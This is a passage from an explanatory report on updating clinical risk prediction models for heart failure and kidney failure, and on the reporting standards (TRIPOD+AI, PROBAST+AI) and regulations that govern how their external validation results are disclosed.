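A hospital can adjust a model in several ways, each needing more local data than the last. In the table, L is the log-odds that the original model gives a patient.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate from local data | Can the AUROC change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the intercept | a + L | 1 | No |
| Correct the intercept and slope | a + b × L | 2 | No, as long as b is positive |
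| Re-estimate the predictors' weights | a + new weights × the same inputs | 1, plus 1 for each new weight | Yes |
| Refit the model, perhaps with new inputs | A new formula | As many as the new formula has | Yes |

Correcting the intercept, a, shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. In the invented system B, where the true odds were half the predicted odds, a would be −0.69. Correcting the slope, b, as well spreads the predictions out or brings them closer together. In system C, where the predictions were too spread out, a would be −0.84 and b would be 0.6. A predicted risk of 1% would become 2.7% and one of 20% would become 16%, matching the observed frequencies.

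Neither correction can restore a model's lost ability to rank patients by risk. Re-estimating the weights can, because it may move a patient whose risk comes mostly from age above one whose risk comes mostly from blood pressure. Refitting can also add new predictors, as when Haider's team added visual acuity to the British retinopathy model.

### What updating recovered in heart failure

The most systematic evidence for heart failure comes from the Tufts team's 2021 paper *Performance of Heart Failure Clinical Prediction Models*, in which Upshaw, Nelson and colleagues reported 42 tests of 24 models on patients from eight clinical trials. All the models predicted outcomes, mostly death, in people who already had heart failure. Fourteen were for patients in hospital with acute heart failure, and the team tested them in one trial of 4,133 people. The other ten were for outpatients with chronic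 heart failure, and the team tested them 28 times in the other seven trials.

The median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for the acute models and to 0.61 for the chronic ones. It would have been 0.68 in both groups if the predicted risks had been right, so a narrower mix of patients explains most of the fall for the acute models but only part of it for the chronic ones. The average error in predicted risk was typically half the frequency of the outcome. For models of death in hospital, it was 1.4 to 7.1 times the frequency, possibly because few trial volunteers died before discharge.

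Correcting the intercept, which shifts all predictions up or down, removed a median of 81% of the calibration error in the acute models but only 23% in the chronic ones. The acute models' calibration slopes were typically not far below 1, so their main error was in the average prediction. The chronic models' predictions were typically about twice as spread out as they should have been, which a shift could not fix. Correcting the slope as well removed 96% of the chronic models' error.

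The next table shows how often a model did worse than the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one. The figures in brackets show how often it did better. In the remaining tests, the model made no difference.

| Version | Acute, acting at half the outcome's frequency | Acute, at twice the frequency | Chronic, at half the frequency | Chronic, at twice the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
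| As published | 29% (14%) | 57% (29%) | 64% (7%) | 43% (14%) |
| Intercept corrected | 14% (43%) | 21% (64%) | 64% (11%) | 50% (25%) |
| Intercept and slope corrected | 7% (43%) | 14% (64%) | 0% (21%) | 14% (18%) |
| All weights re-estimated | 21% (36%) | 14% (79%) | 18% (39%) | 25% (71%) |

When the decision threshold equalled the outcome's frequency, 29% of the models for acute conditions and 4% of the tests of chronic-disease models did worse than the simple policies, but none did after an intercept correction. These tests are part of the larger Tufts set, in which 91% of models risked harm at some threshold, so a simple correction can remove much of that risk.

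For the chronic models, though, the slope correction mostly turned harmful models into harmless ones. After it, 79% of the tests at the lower threshold and 68% at the higher one showed no difference from the simple policies, probably because narrowing the range of predictions had left almost everyone on the same side of the threshold. Re-estimating the weights made more models useful, especially at the higher threshold, but it also made more of them harmful than the slope correction had.

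Re-estimating the weights also restored little of the models' lost ability to rank patients by risk. It raised the chronic models' advantage over guessing by a median of 15%, which would take a model from 0.61 to about 0.63, far below the original 0.76. Even this gain is probably overestimated, because the team re-estimated and tested the weights on the same patients. A hospital in this position would benefit more from better inputs than from new weights.

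### LIFE-Preserved and the choice of average

Even the simplest correction involves a judgement, as a recent heart failure model shows. *Risk prediction in patients with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (Reitsma, Savarese and colleagues, 2026) describes LIFE-Preserved, which predicts hospital admission for heart failure or death from cardiovascular disease in people whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly. The team developed it on 20,332 patients in a Swedish registry and tested it on 28,062 patients in two trials and three sets of routine data.

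The C-statistic was 0.732 in Sweden. In the external tests, it averaged 0.714 in the trials and 0.658 in the routine data. Predicted risks were about right in three of the five sources. In the EMPEROR-Preserved trial, the model predicted 1.55 times as many cases as occurred among women and 1.31 times as many among men. In English hospital records, the ratios were 1.24 and 1.28, respectively. The team divided the predictions in these two sources by constants, which guaranteed that predicted and observed risks would agree on average. After this correction, the plots also showed no serious errors at high or low risk.

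Reitsma and colleagues nevertheless recommend the uncorrected model for daily practice because they consider the Swedish registry the most representative of routine care. This is a good reason to ignore the constant from the trial, which excluded many of the sickest patients, but it is less convincing for England, where the data came from ordinary hospitals. An English patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have had a true risk of about 24%. The team suggests that patient selection and measurement during the Covid-19 pandemic may have contributed to this difference, so the English constant may not stay accurate. A hospital there would do better to check the model against its own recent patients than to rely on either the uncorrected model or the English constant.

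### The kidney failure risk equation

The strongest case for a modest correction comes from chronic kidney disease. The kidney failure risk equation estimates the chance that a person with the disease will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. Its usual version has four inputs: age, sex, the kidneys' filtration rate and the amount of albumin (a protein) in the urine. Researchers developed it using data from only 3,449 patients of kidney specialists in Ontario.

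In *Multinational assessment of accuracy of equations for predicting risk of kidney failure*, Tangri, Grams and colleagues (2016) tested these equations on 721,357 people in 31 cohorts from more than 30 countries. The average C-statistic was 0.90 at two years and 0.88 at five. Re-estimating the weights using all the cohorts did not improve how well the equations ranked people by risk overall. Ranking improved in five cohorts and worsened in five.

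The equation probably performs well in new settings because two of its inputs measure the disease itself, in units that laboratories have largely standardised. The patients' kidney function also ranged from mildly reduced to near failure, which makes it easier to rank them by risk.

The predicted risks were less stable, adequate in most North American cohorts but too high in some others. Tangri and colleagues therefore lowered the baseline risk outside North America by 32.9% at two years and 16.5% at five. This improved predictions in 12 of 15 cohorts at two years and 10 of 13 at five, but some improvement was to be expected because they tested the correction on the same cohorts they had used to calculate it. Using the same correction across Europe, Asia and Australasia also left large differences between cohorts.

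Later tests of this corrected version still found errors. *Recalibrating the kidney failure risk equation for a Mediterranean European population* (Bundó-Luque, Cunillera-Puértolas and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 165,371 primary care patients in Catalonia, whose average age was 78. It ranked patients by risk very well, with a C-statistic of 0.932, but overestimated that risk. Changing only the baseline risk made the overestimation worse.

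That result is weaker evidence against simple corrections than it appears, because the team did not use the usual method. An ordinary intercept correction makes the total number of predicted cases match the number observed, so it could not have made an overall overestimate worse. The team instead took the baseline risk, that of a 70-year-old with fairly advanced kidney disease, from a newly fitted model and combined it with the old equation's weights. This raised low predicted risks, which were already too high, by about 35%. The new baseline made sense only with the new model's weights, including a weight for age three times that in the old equation.

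Re-estimating all the weights reduced the overestimation and raised the C-statistic to 0.947, and allowing for deaths raised it to 0.950. The original equation treats people who die as if they could still need dialysis later, which inflates the predicted risk in a population where 21% died first. *Validation of the kidney failure risk equation* (2026), a protocol for a test in Thailand, handles deaths the original way in its main analysis. That will make the results easier to compare with older ones, but a Thai patient's actual chance of starting dialysis will be lower than the estimate.

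The errors can go in either direction. *The kidney failure risk equation in people with CKD and multimorbidity* (2025) reports up to 2.18 times as many cases as the equation predicted in British and Swedish data, in an analysis that did not account for deaths.

*Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* (Caldinelli, Faucon and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the equation would improve decisions about who should see a kidney specialist. International guidelines suggest referral at a five-year risk of 3% to 5%, while Swedish criteria use cut-offs for age, kidney function and albumin. The study reports enough counts to calculate net benefit for a doctor who would refer at a true risk of 5%.

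| Referral rule | Records flagged | Followed by dialysis or transplant | False alarms | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish criteria | 328,039 | 36,939 | 291,100 | 0.024 |
| Equation above 5% | 219,313 | 36,565 | 182,748 | 0.030 |
| Equation above 15% | 130,654 | 34,640 | 96,014 | 0.033 |

The counts cover 887,388 test results from 192,964 people, so one patient can appear many times. Even so, the equation clearly performs better than the existing criteria. At the 5% cut-off, it produces over a third fewer false alarms but flags about 1% fewer true cases.

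The last row is odd, because a correct model should do best when its cut-off equals the risk at which the doctor would act. Caldinelli and colleagues report that the equation underestimated five-year risk in all groups, but their counts suggest that it overestimated risk. Of the 88,659 records with a predicted risk between 5% and 15%, only 1,925 (2.2%) were followed by dialysis or a transplant within five years. Even doubled to allow for incomplete follow-up, that figure would be below 5%. When the team re-estimated the weights on Stockholm data, calibration improved, but the new version ranked patients slightly less well at the recommended cut-offs. The evidence therefore supports using the equation in Stockholm, but it is unclear how much correction the predicted risks still need, or even whether they should be raised or lowered.

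### When local data are too few

These teams had thousands or hundreds of thousands of patients, but a single practice may have only 39 new heart failure cases a year. A correction based on so few cases can do more harm than good.

For a rare disease, the chance error in an intercept correction is about 1/√d on the log scale, where d is the number of local cases. With 39 cases the error is 0.16, so if the model's average predicted risk is already within about 17% of the truth, the correction will, on average, make it worse. With ten cases, the same is true if the average risk is within about 37% of the truth. For a model that ranks patients as well as FIND-HF did in Britain, correcting the slope with 39 cases helps only if the true slope is below about 0.86 or above 1.14.

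Re-estimating the weights requires even more data. Each number estimated from local patients adds roughly the same chance error, by the usual statistical measure of how well predicted risks fit outcomes. Re-estimating an intercept and eight weights therefore adds about nine times as much error as correcting the intercept alone. It is worthwhile only if replacing the old weights removes more error than re-estimating them adds.

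A practice can correct its predictions partially, and correct them more fully as it accumulates cases. In Takada's English data, the ratio of observed to predicted cases varied between practices with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the log scale. Given that much real variation, a practice with one year of cases should correct about 60% of the error it sees, and one with five years about 90%. A practice that had 25% more cases than predicted in its first year would therefore raise its predicted odds by about 15%.

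### When a model changes the outcomes used to check it

Updating a model assumes that local outcomes show what would have happened without it, which is no longer true once doctors act on its predictions.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% risk of heart failure, and the model predicts this correctly. Doctors treat everyone above 18%, and the treatment prevents a quarter of the cases, so 150 people develop heart failure instead of 200. A tester would conclude that the model predicts a third too many cases and would lower the predicted risks to about 15%. The next 1,000 such patients would then fall below the treatment threshold and go untreated, and 200 would develop heart failure. The updated predictions would have been correct for treated patients, but doctors need to know the risk without treatment to decide whom to treat.

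New treatments cause a similar problem even when the model has no part in the decision. Fewer than 1% of the Swedish patients used for LIFE-Preserved took SGLT2 inhibitors, a drug class that lowers the rate of heart failure admissions and cardiovascular deaths by about a fifth. If every patient took one, a model that was otherwise correct would predict about 25% too many of these events.

In this case the hospital can adjust for the drug directly. Reitsma and colleagues multiplied the event rate by the effect measured in the EMPEROR-Preserved trial, and calibration was then similar in patients who took the drug and those who took a placebo. The adjustment depends on knowing who received the treatment and how well it works. That is harder when a warning leads to a mixture of scans, advice and prescriptions. A hospital may then have to hide the scores of a randomly chosen group of patients,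 which is easier to justify while nobody knows whether showing them helps.

### Trials of warnings from health records

Calculating net benefit means assuming that doctors act on a warning and that acting helps. A trial can test both assumptions, and the few trials in chronic disease have been disappointing.

REVEAL-HF (2022) enrolled 3,124 adults in hospital with acute heart failure. According to The Hospitalist, it took place at four Yale-affiliated centres. For half the patients, an alert showed the doctor the estimated risk of death within a year when the doctor entered orders. The alerts brought no benefit. AJMC reports that doctors referred high-risk patients to palliative care more often than other patients, but did so equally often with and without the alert. The investigators said their findings suggested "limited utility of an information-alone approach". The lead investigator acknowledged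 that many doctors may have paid little attention to the alerts, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of a risk estimate that doctors read and use.

A second trial gave doctors support beyond a risk score. Jhamb, Weltman and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record Population Health Management for Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, searched the records of 101 primary care practices in Pennsylvania for people at high risk of kidney failure who were not seeing a specialist. Patients qualified if they had very low kidney function, a five-year risk of at least 4% by the kidney failure equation, or a high risk by an in-house machine-learning model. In a randomly chosen half of the practices, kidney specialists sent the doctors advice, pharmacists reviewed the patients' drugs, and nurses offered education.

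Over a median of 17 months, 7.6% of the 754 patients in these practices lost at least 40% of their kidney function or reached kidney failure, compared with 8.6% of the 842 others. After adjustment, the hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' event rates) was 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.38. However, patients in these practices took ACE inhibitors or similar drugs, which protect the kidneys, for 197 days of the year, compared with 163 for the others. Better treatment may take longer than 17 months to show in kidney function.

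The trial also shows that a technical change can easily alter who counts as high risk. At screening, 74% of patients with a calculated risk were above the 4% cut-off. The share fell to 52% when Jhamb and colleagues calculated kidney function at the start of the study with a newer formula. They also averaged two blood tests for the second figure, which may have contributed to the drop, since some patients will have qualified at screening because of one unusually poor result. A health system that changes its laboratory formula would have to check the risk equation again, even if its patients were the same.

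Neither trial tested an early-warning model for undiagnosed heart failure or retinopathy, and neither compared an updated model with the original. Such a comparison would require a much larger trial than Jhamb's, which recorded 129 cases of kidney decline or failure. A trial would need almost 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in their rate, and more if it assigned whole practices to each version of the model. The trial could first measure outcomes that appear sooner, such as confirmed new diagnoses and unnecessary scans, but it would still have to follow patients for years to find out whether earlier diagnosis improved their health.

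## What reporting standards require and whether they make results comparable

Two AUROCs are not necessarily comparable just because both papers report them "on external data". *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) found two models with external results. One had an AUROC of 0.970 in later patients at the same institution, and the other had an AUROC of 0.758 at a different hospital. The review concludes that these figures are not directly comparable.

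To compare two results, a reader needs seven facts about each test. The examples show how each fact can change the result or its meaning.

- **Population.** A model whose risks are all correct can have an AUROC of 0.74 among varied patients and 0.59 among similar ones.
- **Prediction date.** TRisk's developers scored each patient on a random day before follow-up ended, and for many patients it ended with death.
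- **Time horizon.** DT-Transformer's median AUROC was 0.871 for a patient's next diagnosis, but 0.713 for new diagnoses after a year's gap.
- **Outcome definition.** FIND-HF scored 0.85 in Taiwan, where only hospital admissions counted, and 0.786 in its British development data.
- **Missing data.** Nakao's team could calculate the PCP-HF score for only 1.1% of people in CPRD GOLD.
- **Changes to the model.** TRisk's C-statistic in Boston was 0.802 after fine-tuning and about 0.76 without it.
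- **Uncertainty.** The Dutch day-clinic model scored 0.65 at a second hospital, with an interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.77.

### TRIPOD+AI and what a paper should state

The main reporting standard is TRIPOD+AI, a checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues drew up with the help of surveys of researchers, clinicians, journal editors and others (*TRIPOD+AI statement*, 2024). It covers every kind of prediction model and replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which dealt mainly with regression. It has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. Eight parts apply only to building a model, so an external validation has to cover the other 44. A separate 13-item list covers abstracts.

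The table shows where the seven facts appear in each list.

| Fact | Full checklist | Abstract checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Data source, setting, entry criteria and patient characteristics | Data source, setting and entry criteria |
| Prediction date | Only indirectly, through when testers measured the inputs | Not covered |
| Time horizon | Covered | Covered |
| Outcome definition | Definition, and how and when testers assessed it | Name of the outcome |
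| Missing data | How much was missing and how testers handled it | Not covered |
| Changes to the model | Any updating, with the new model and its results | Not covered |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals |

Four reporting requirements apply only to studies that test an existing model. Researchers must explain how they calculated the predictions, compare the new patients with those used to develop the model, describe any updating, and report the updated model's results. A paper that followed these rules would present a fine-tuned model's AUROC as the result of updating, so readers could distinguish it from the original model's performance.

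The checklist has gaps, however. Authors must list the accuracy measures they used, and calibration is given as an example, but they don't have to measure it. A paper that reported only an AUROC, and explained why, could arguably comply, because Collins and colleagues intend the checklist to govern how researchers describe their work, not how they do it. The checklist also has no item for the spread of the model's predicted log-odds, which readers need to estimate how much of a fall in AUROC comes from patient mix.

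Studies of many hospitals need to report more detail, because one pooled AUROC can hide large differences between hospitals. For such studies, TRIPOD+AI refers readers to TRIPOD-Cluster (2023), a checklist for data in which patients are grouped by hospital, practice or country. But TRIPOD+AI requires results on variation between places only if the study examined it. In Takada's English data, a paper could have reported only the average ratio of observed to predicted cases, which was close to 1, and left out how widely that ratio varied between practices.

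### PROBAST+AI and whether to trust the result

A paper can fully report a bad study. The Vietnamese team that tried 31 inputs on 53 deaths reported both numbers and acknowledged that the sample was too small. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) published *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging the study itself, to replace the original PROBAST of 2019.

The tool has 16 questions about how well developers built a model and 18 about risk of bias in a test of it. Bias here means a systematic error in the measured accuracy, in either direction. The questions fall into four groups: patients and data sources, inputs, outcome, and analysis. Several address faults that inflate an AUROC, such as inputs unavailable at the time of prediction, leaks between training and test data, and too few patients. Another is about whether testers evaluated accuracy appropriately, for example through calibration, discrimination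 and net benefit. An assessor could therefore mark down a test that reported only an AUROC, even if the paper met the wording of TRIPOD+AI.

Assessors also judge applicability, meaning whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the use they have in mind. This judgement is the most relevant to the hospital's problem, and it depends on who is making it. The Taiwanese test of FIND-HF would raise little concern for a service that wants to prevent heart failure admissions, but serious concern for a general practice looking for undiagnosed disease.

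PROBAST+AI does not settle what "external" means. Moons and colleagues define external validation as a test on patients whose data played no part in development or internal validation, so later patients at the same hospital would qualify. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) reserve the term for data from institutions that did not contribute to training, but elsewhere in the paper they also accept data from another period. None of the 18 questions deals directly with whether testers changed the model. A reader therefore has to check what the test involved and cannot rely on the label or on a rating of low bias. The ratings may also vary, since assessors often disagreed when they applied the original PROBAST.

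### How often papers report calibration

Several recent reviews have counted how many papers report calibration. They cover models in clinical use (*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, 2025), kidney transplants (*Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, 2026), sepsis in intensive care (*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, 2026) and sepsis after abdominal surgery (*Before Sepsis Strikes*, 2026). *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020), an older study, covered seven leading general medical journals.

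| Papers | Number | Share that assessed calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general journals, 2012–2014 | 32 | 66% |
| Leading general journals, 2016–2017 | 38 | 87% |
| Models in clinical use, external validations only | 15 | 40% |
| Kidney transplant models | 156 | 45% |
| Intensive care sepsis models | 75 | 51% |
| Models of sepsis after surgery | 45 | 20% |

Outside the leading journals, at most about half of the papers assessed calibration, and many of those gave little that a reader could compare. Only 11 of the 156 kidney transplant papers (7%) reported a calibration slope or intercept. By contrast, 64 of the 75 intensive care papers gave an AUROC that reviewers could extract.

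None of these reviews covers early-warning models for heart failure or retinopathy. The closest evidence comes from the Tufts registry of cardiovascular models, where 86% of models had no published external results on calibration by 2017. Most rows in the table also include papers that only built a model, and a model's average calibration is almost automatically good in the data used to build it. The 40% for external validations is therefore the most relevant figure, though it is based on 15 models.

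External validation is still uncommon in some journals. Marconi and Cabitza searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found it in 3.7% of machine-learning papers. They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so they will have missed papers that mention external validation only in the main text. Practice is changing, as 232 of the 239 papers they found came from the last five years searched.

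### Why an overall adherence score can mislead

Reviewers often reduce a paper's reporting to the percentage of TRIPOD items it meets, which can hide the omission of essential items. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026), a review of models for a tear in the body's main artery, gives an overall figure of 78.7%. Every paper had an adequate title, abstract and statement of limitations, but only 37.5% defined their inputs and 27.5% gave the full model. Without those details, nobody outside the original team can run the model on their own patients to validate it.

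The same pattern appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025), which scored 28 studies of cancer patients against TRIPOD+AI. Average adherence was 60%, but only 18% of the studies dealt with variation in the model or its accuracy between groups or places. Only 14% reported on updating the model, although some of the others may not have updated theirs.

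Adherence scores from different reviews are also hard to compare. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (2025) reported a median of 57%. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) reported an average of 34%, with 38% for conventional models and 28% for machine learning. The reviewers scored conventional models against the 2015 checklist and machine-learning models against the longer 2024 one, which may explain part of that gap. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a standard scoring system that should make future reviews more consistent. For a hospital comparing two models, though, which items are missing matters more than how many.

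### Whether the checklists changed practice

Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues compared papers from before and after the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The average share of items that papers reported barely changed, from 74% to 76% (confidence interval for the change, −4 to 7 percentage points). Papers that cited TRIPOD did not report more completely than the rest. The share of abstracts that met every requirement fell from 16% to 8%.

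The rise in calibration reporting, from 66% to 87%, is more encouraging, but the samples are small, so the approximate interval for the rise is wide, from 2 to 41 percentage points. The share of papers that only tested existing models also grew, from 13% to 26%, and such papers have more reason to report calibration. The team makes no causal claim, which seems right.

*The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* (2023) found a similarly small increase over a longer period, from 43.9% of items in 2011–2015 to 46.7% in 2016–2020.

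The first evidence on TRIPOD+AI is no more encouraging. In *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, Singh (2025) checked 522 abstracts on AI models in orthopaedics from the 18 months before the checklist appeared and the 18 months after.

| Item in the abstract | Before (214) | After (308) |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of accuracy | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Numbers of patients and outcomes | 32.7% | 39.9% |
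| Accuracy with confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant, and no abstract met all four requirements. Singh was the only rater and did not check the full papers. Eighteen months is also a short time, because many of the later papers will have been written before their authors could have seen the checklist. The study found no quick effect of TRIPOD+AI on these abstracts, but a slower effect is still possible.

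Singh argues that journals should enforce the checklist, for example by requiring a completed copy with each submission, and cites evidence that this worked for other guidelines. However, in the 2020 study, papers in journals that required TRIPOD were no more complete than the rest. Some of these papers may have appeared before their journal had the requirement, because the team classified journals by their rules at the time of its analysis. The five papers that included a completed checklist reported 80% of items on average, slightly more than the others, but five papers are too few to show that the checklist was the reason. A journal could test enforcement properly by requiring the checklist from a random half of its authors.

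### What the law requires developers to disclose

Companies that sell models often publish no paper, so a hospital may depend on what the law makes them disclose. In the United States, the law will soon require less disclosure. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offer. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the tool's intended population, its training data, how the developer validated it, its performance, and plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users had to be able to read them in plain language. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

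The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to end the requirement for source attributes, also known as model cards. In a letter of February 2026, the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Model cards were not among the requirements that ONC decided to keep (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

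ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. ONC's stated aim in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) is to reduce the burden on developers and give them and health services more flexibility. The change matters most to hospitals that use models from their record supplier, as about three-quarters of American hospitals with predictive AI did in 2025. These hospitals can still demand the same information before signing a contract, but a small hospital has little power to insist.

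The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. A formula with eight visible inputs therefore has a better case for exemption than a neural network. For AI that counts as a device, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers describe their test data and how accuracy varies between groups of patients.

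The EU AI Act (2024), which classes many AI medical devices as high-risk, will go further by requiring their manufacturers to state the device's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They take effect in August 2027 under the Act as passed, and the European Commission proposed a further delay in November 2025. Marconi and Cabitza point out that "validation" in the Act mainly means checking before deployment that a trained system performs as expected. Readers may therefore learn little from the stated accuracy about how the model performed in another health system.

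### Two abstracts against the checklist

Many readers see only a paper's abstract, so what it omits matters. Two abstracts on heart failure models leave out different things.

The 2022 abstract on the PCP-HF score in Israel gives the outcome, the time horizons and the number of people, but no figure for calibration. This omission would not clearly break the abstract checklist, which, like the full checklist, mentions calibration only as an example of a measure that authors might use.

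The 2025 abstract on a deep-learning model of deterioration in heart failure reports an external C-statistic of 0.79, but does not make clear whether this is for the original network or a retrained one. The abstract checklist has no item on this distinction.

An abstract could meet all 13 items and still omit the prediction date, the handling of missing data and any changes to the model. The sentence "We applied the published model without changes" would address the last omission and add only seven words to the abstract.

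### A results table that allows comparison

The table below is a template for reporting external validations, filled in with invented results for a model that predicts heart failure within a year. In its development data, the model had an AUROC of 0.80, and its predicted log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.2.

| | Health system F | Health system G |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and setting | General practice, aged 60 to 75 | General practice, aged 40 and over |
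| Prediction date | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |
| Time horizon | One year | One year |
| Outcome | First heart failure code in practice or hospital records | First heart failure code in practice or hospital records |
| Missing inputs | Blood pressure, 12%; estimated from other inputs | Blood pressure, 15%; estimated from other inputs |
| Changes to the model | None | None |
| People (cases) | 20,000 (200) | 40,000 (400) |
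| Standard deviation of predicted log-odds | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.71 (0.69–0.74) |
| AUROC expected from patient mix alone | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Observed ÷ expected cases (95% interval) | 1.02 (0.89–1.17) | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) |
| Calibration slope (95% interval) | 1.00 (0.83–1.17) | 0.67 (0.59–0.75) |
| Net benefit when acting at a risk of 2% | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |

Two rows, the spread of the predicted log-odds and the AUROC expected from patient mix, go beyond TRIPOD+AI. Testers can calculate both in minutes from the predicted risks alone. The ratio of observed to expected cases is safer to report than a calibration intercept, which readers can interpret only if they know whether the testers held the slope at 1. A team that updates the model should add a column for the new version, with results from patients not used in the update. A team with data from many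 practices should add the prediction interval for a new practice.

The model's AUROC is equally low in F and G, but for different reasons, which readers could not have known if the two papers had reported only AUROCs. In F, the predicted risks are accurate and the AUROC is lower because the patients are closer in age, so updating the model would achieve nothing. In G, the patients are as varied as the original ones, but the model predicts too many cases and its risks are too spread out. Correcting the intercept and slope would fix the predicted risks, and re-estimating the weights might improve the ranking.

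A reporting checklist can expose differences in studies' populations and outcome definitions, but it cannot make the studies comparable. Ranking people aged 60 to 75 by risk is harder than ranking everyone over 40, however fully each study describes its patients. *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists differing target populations and inconsistent outcome definitions among the main limits of models for heart and artery disease in diabetes.

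A hospital needs to know why the results differ and which population is more like its own, but it seldom needs the two populations to be the same. The table provides much of this information. A practice with patients of all ages would learn more from G and would know to check its average predicted risk first.

This reasoning works only for differences that somebody has measured. F and G have the same outcome definition, but doctors in G might wait for a heart scan before they enter a heart failure code, while doctors in F enter one on suspicion. The model would then seem to predict too many cases in G even if the disease were just as common there. Each team could detect this by checking a few hundred records against the full clinical notes, including some from patients without a code, and reporting how many codes were wrong and how many cases had no code.
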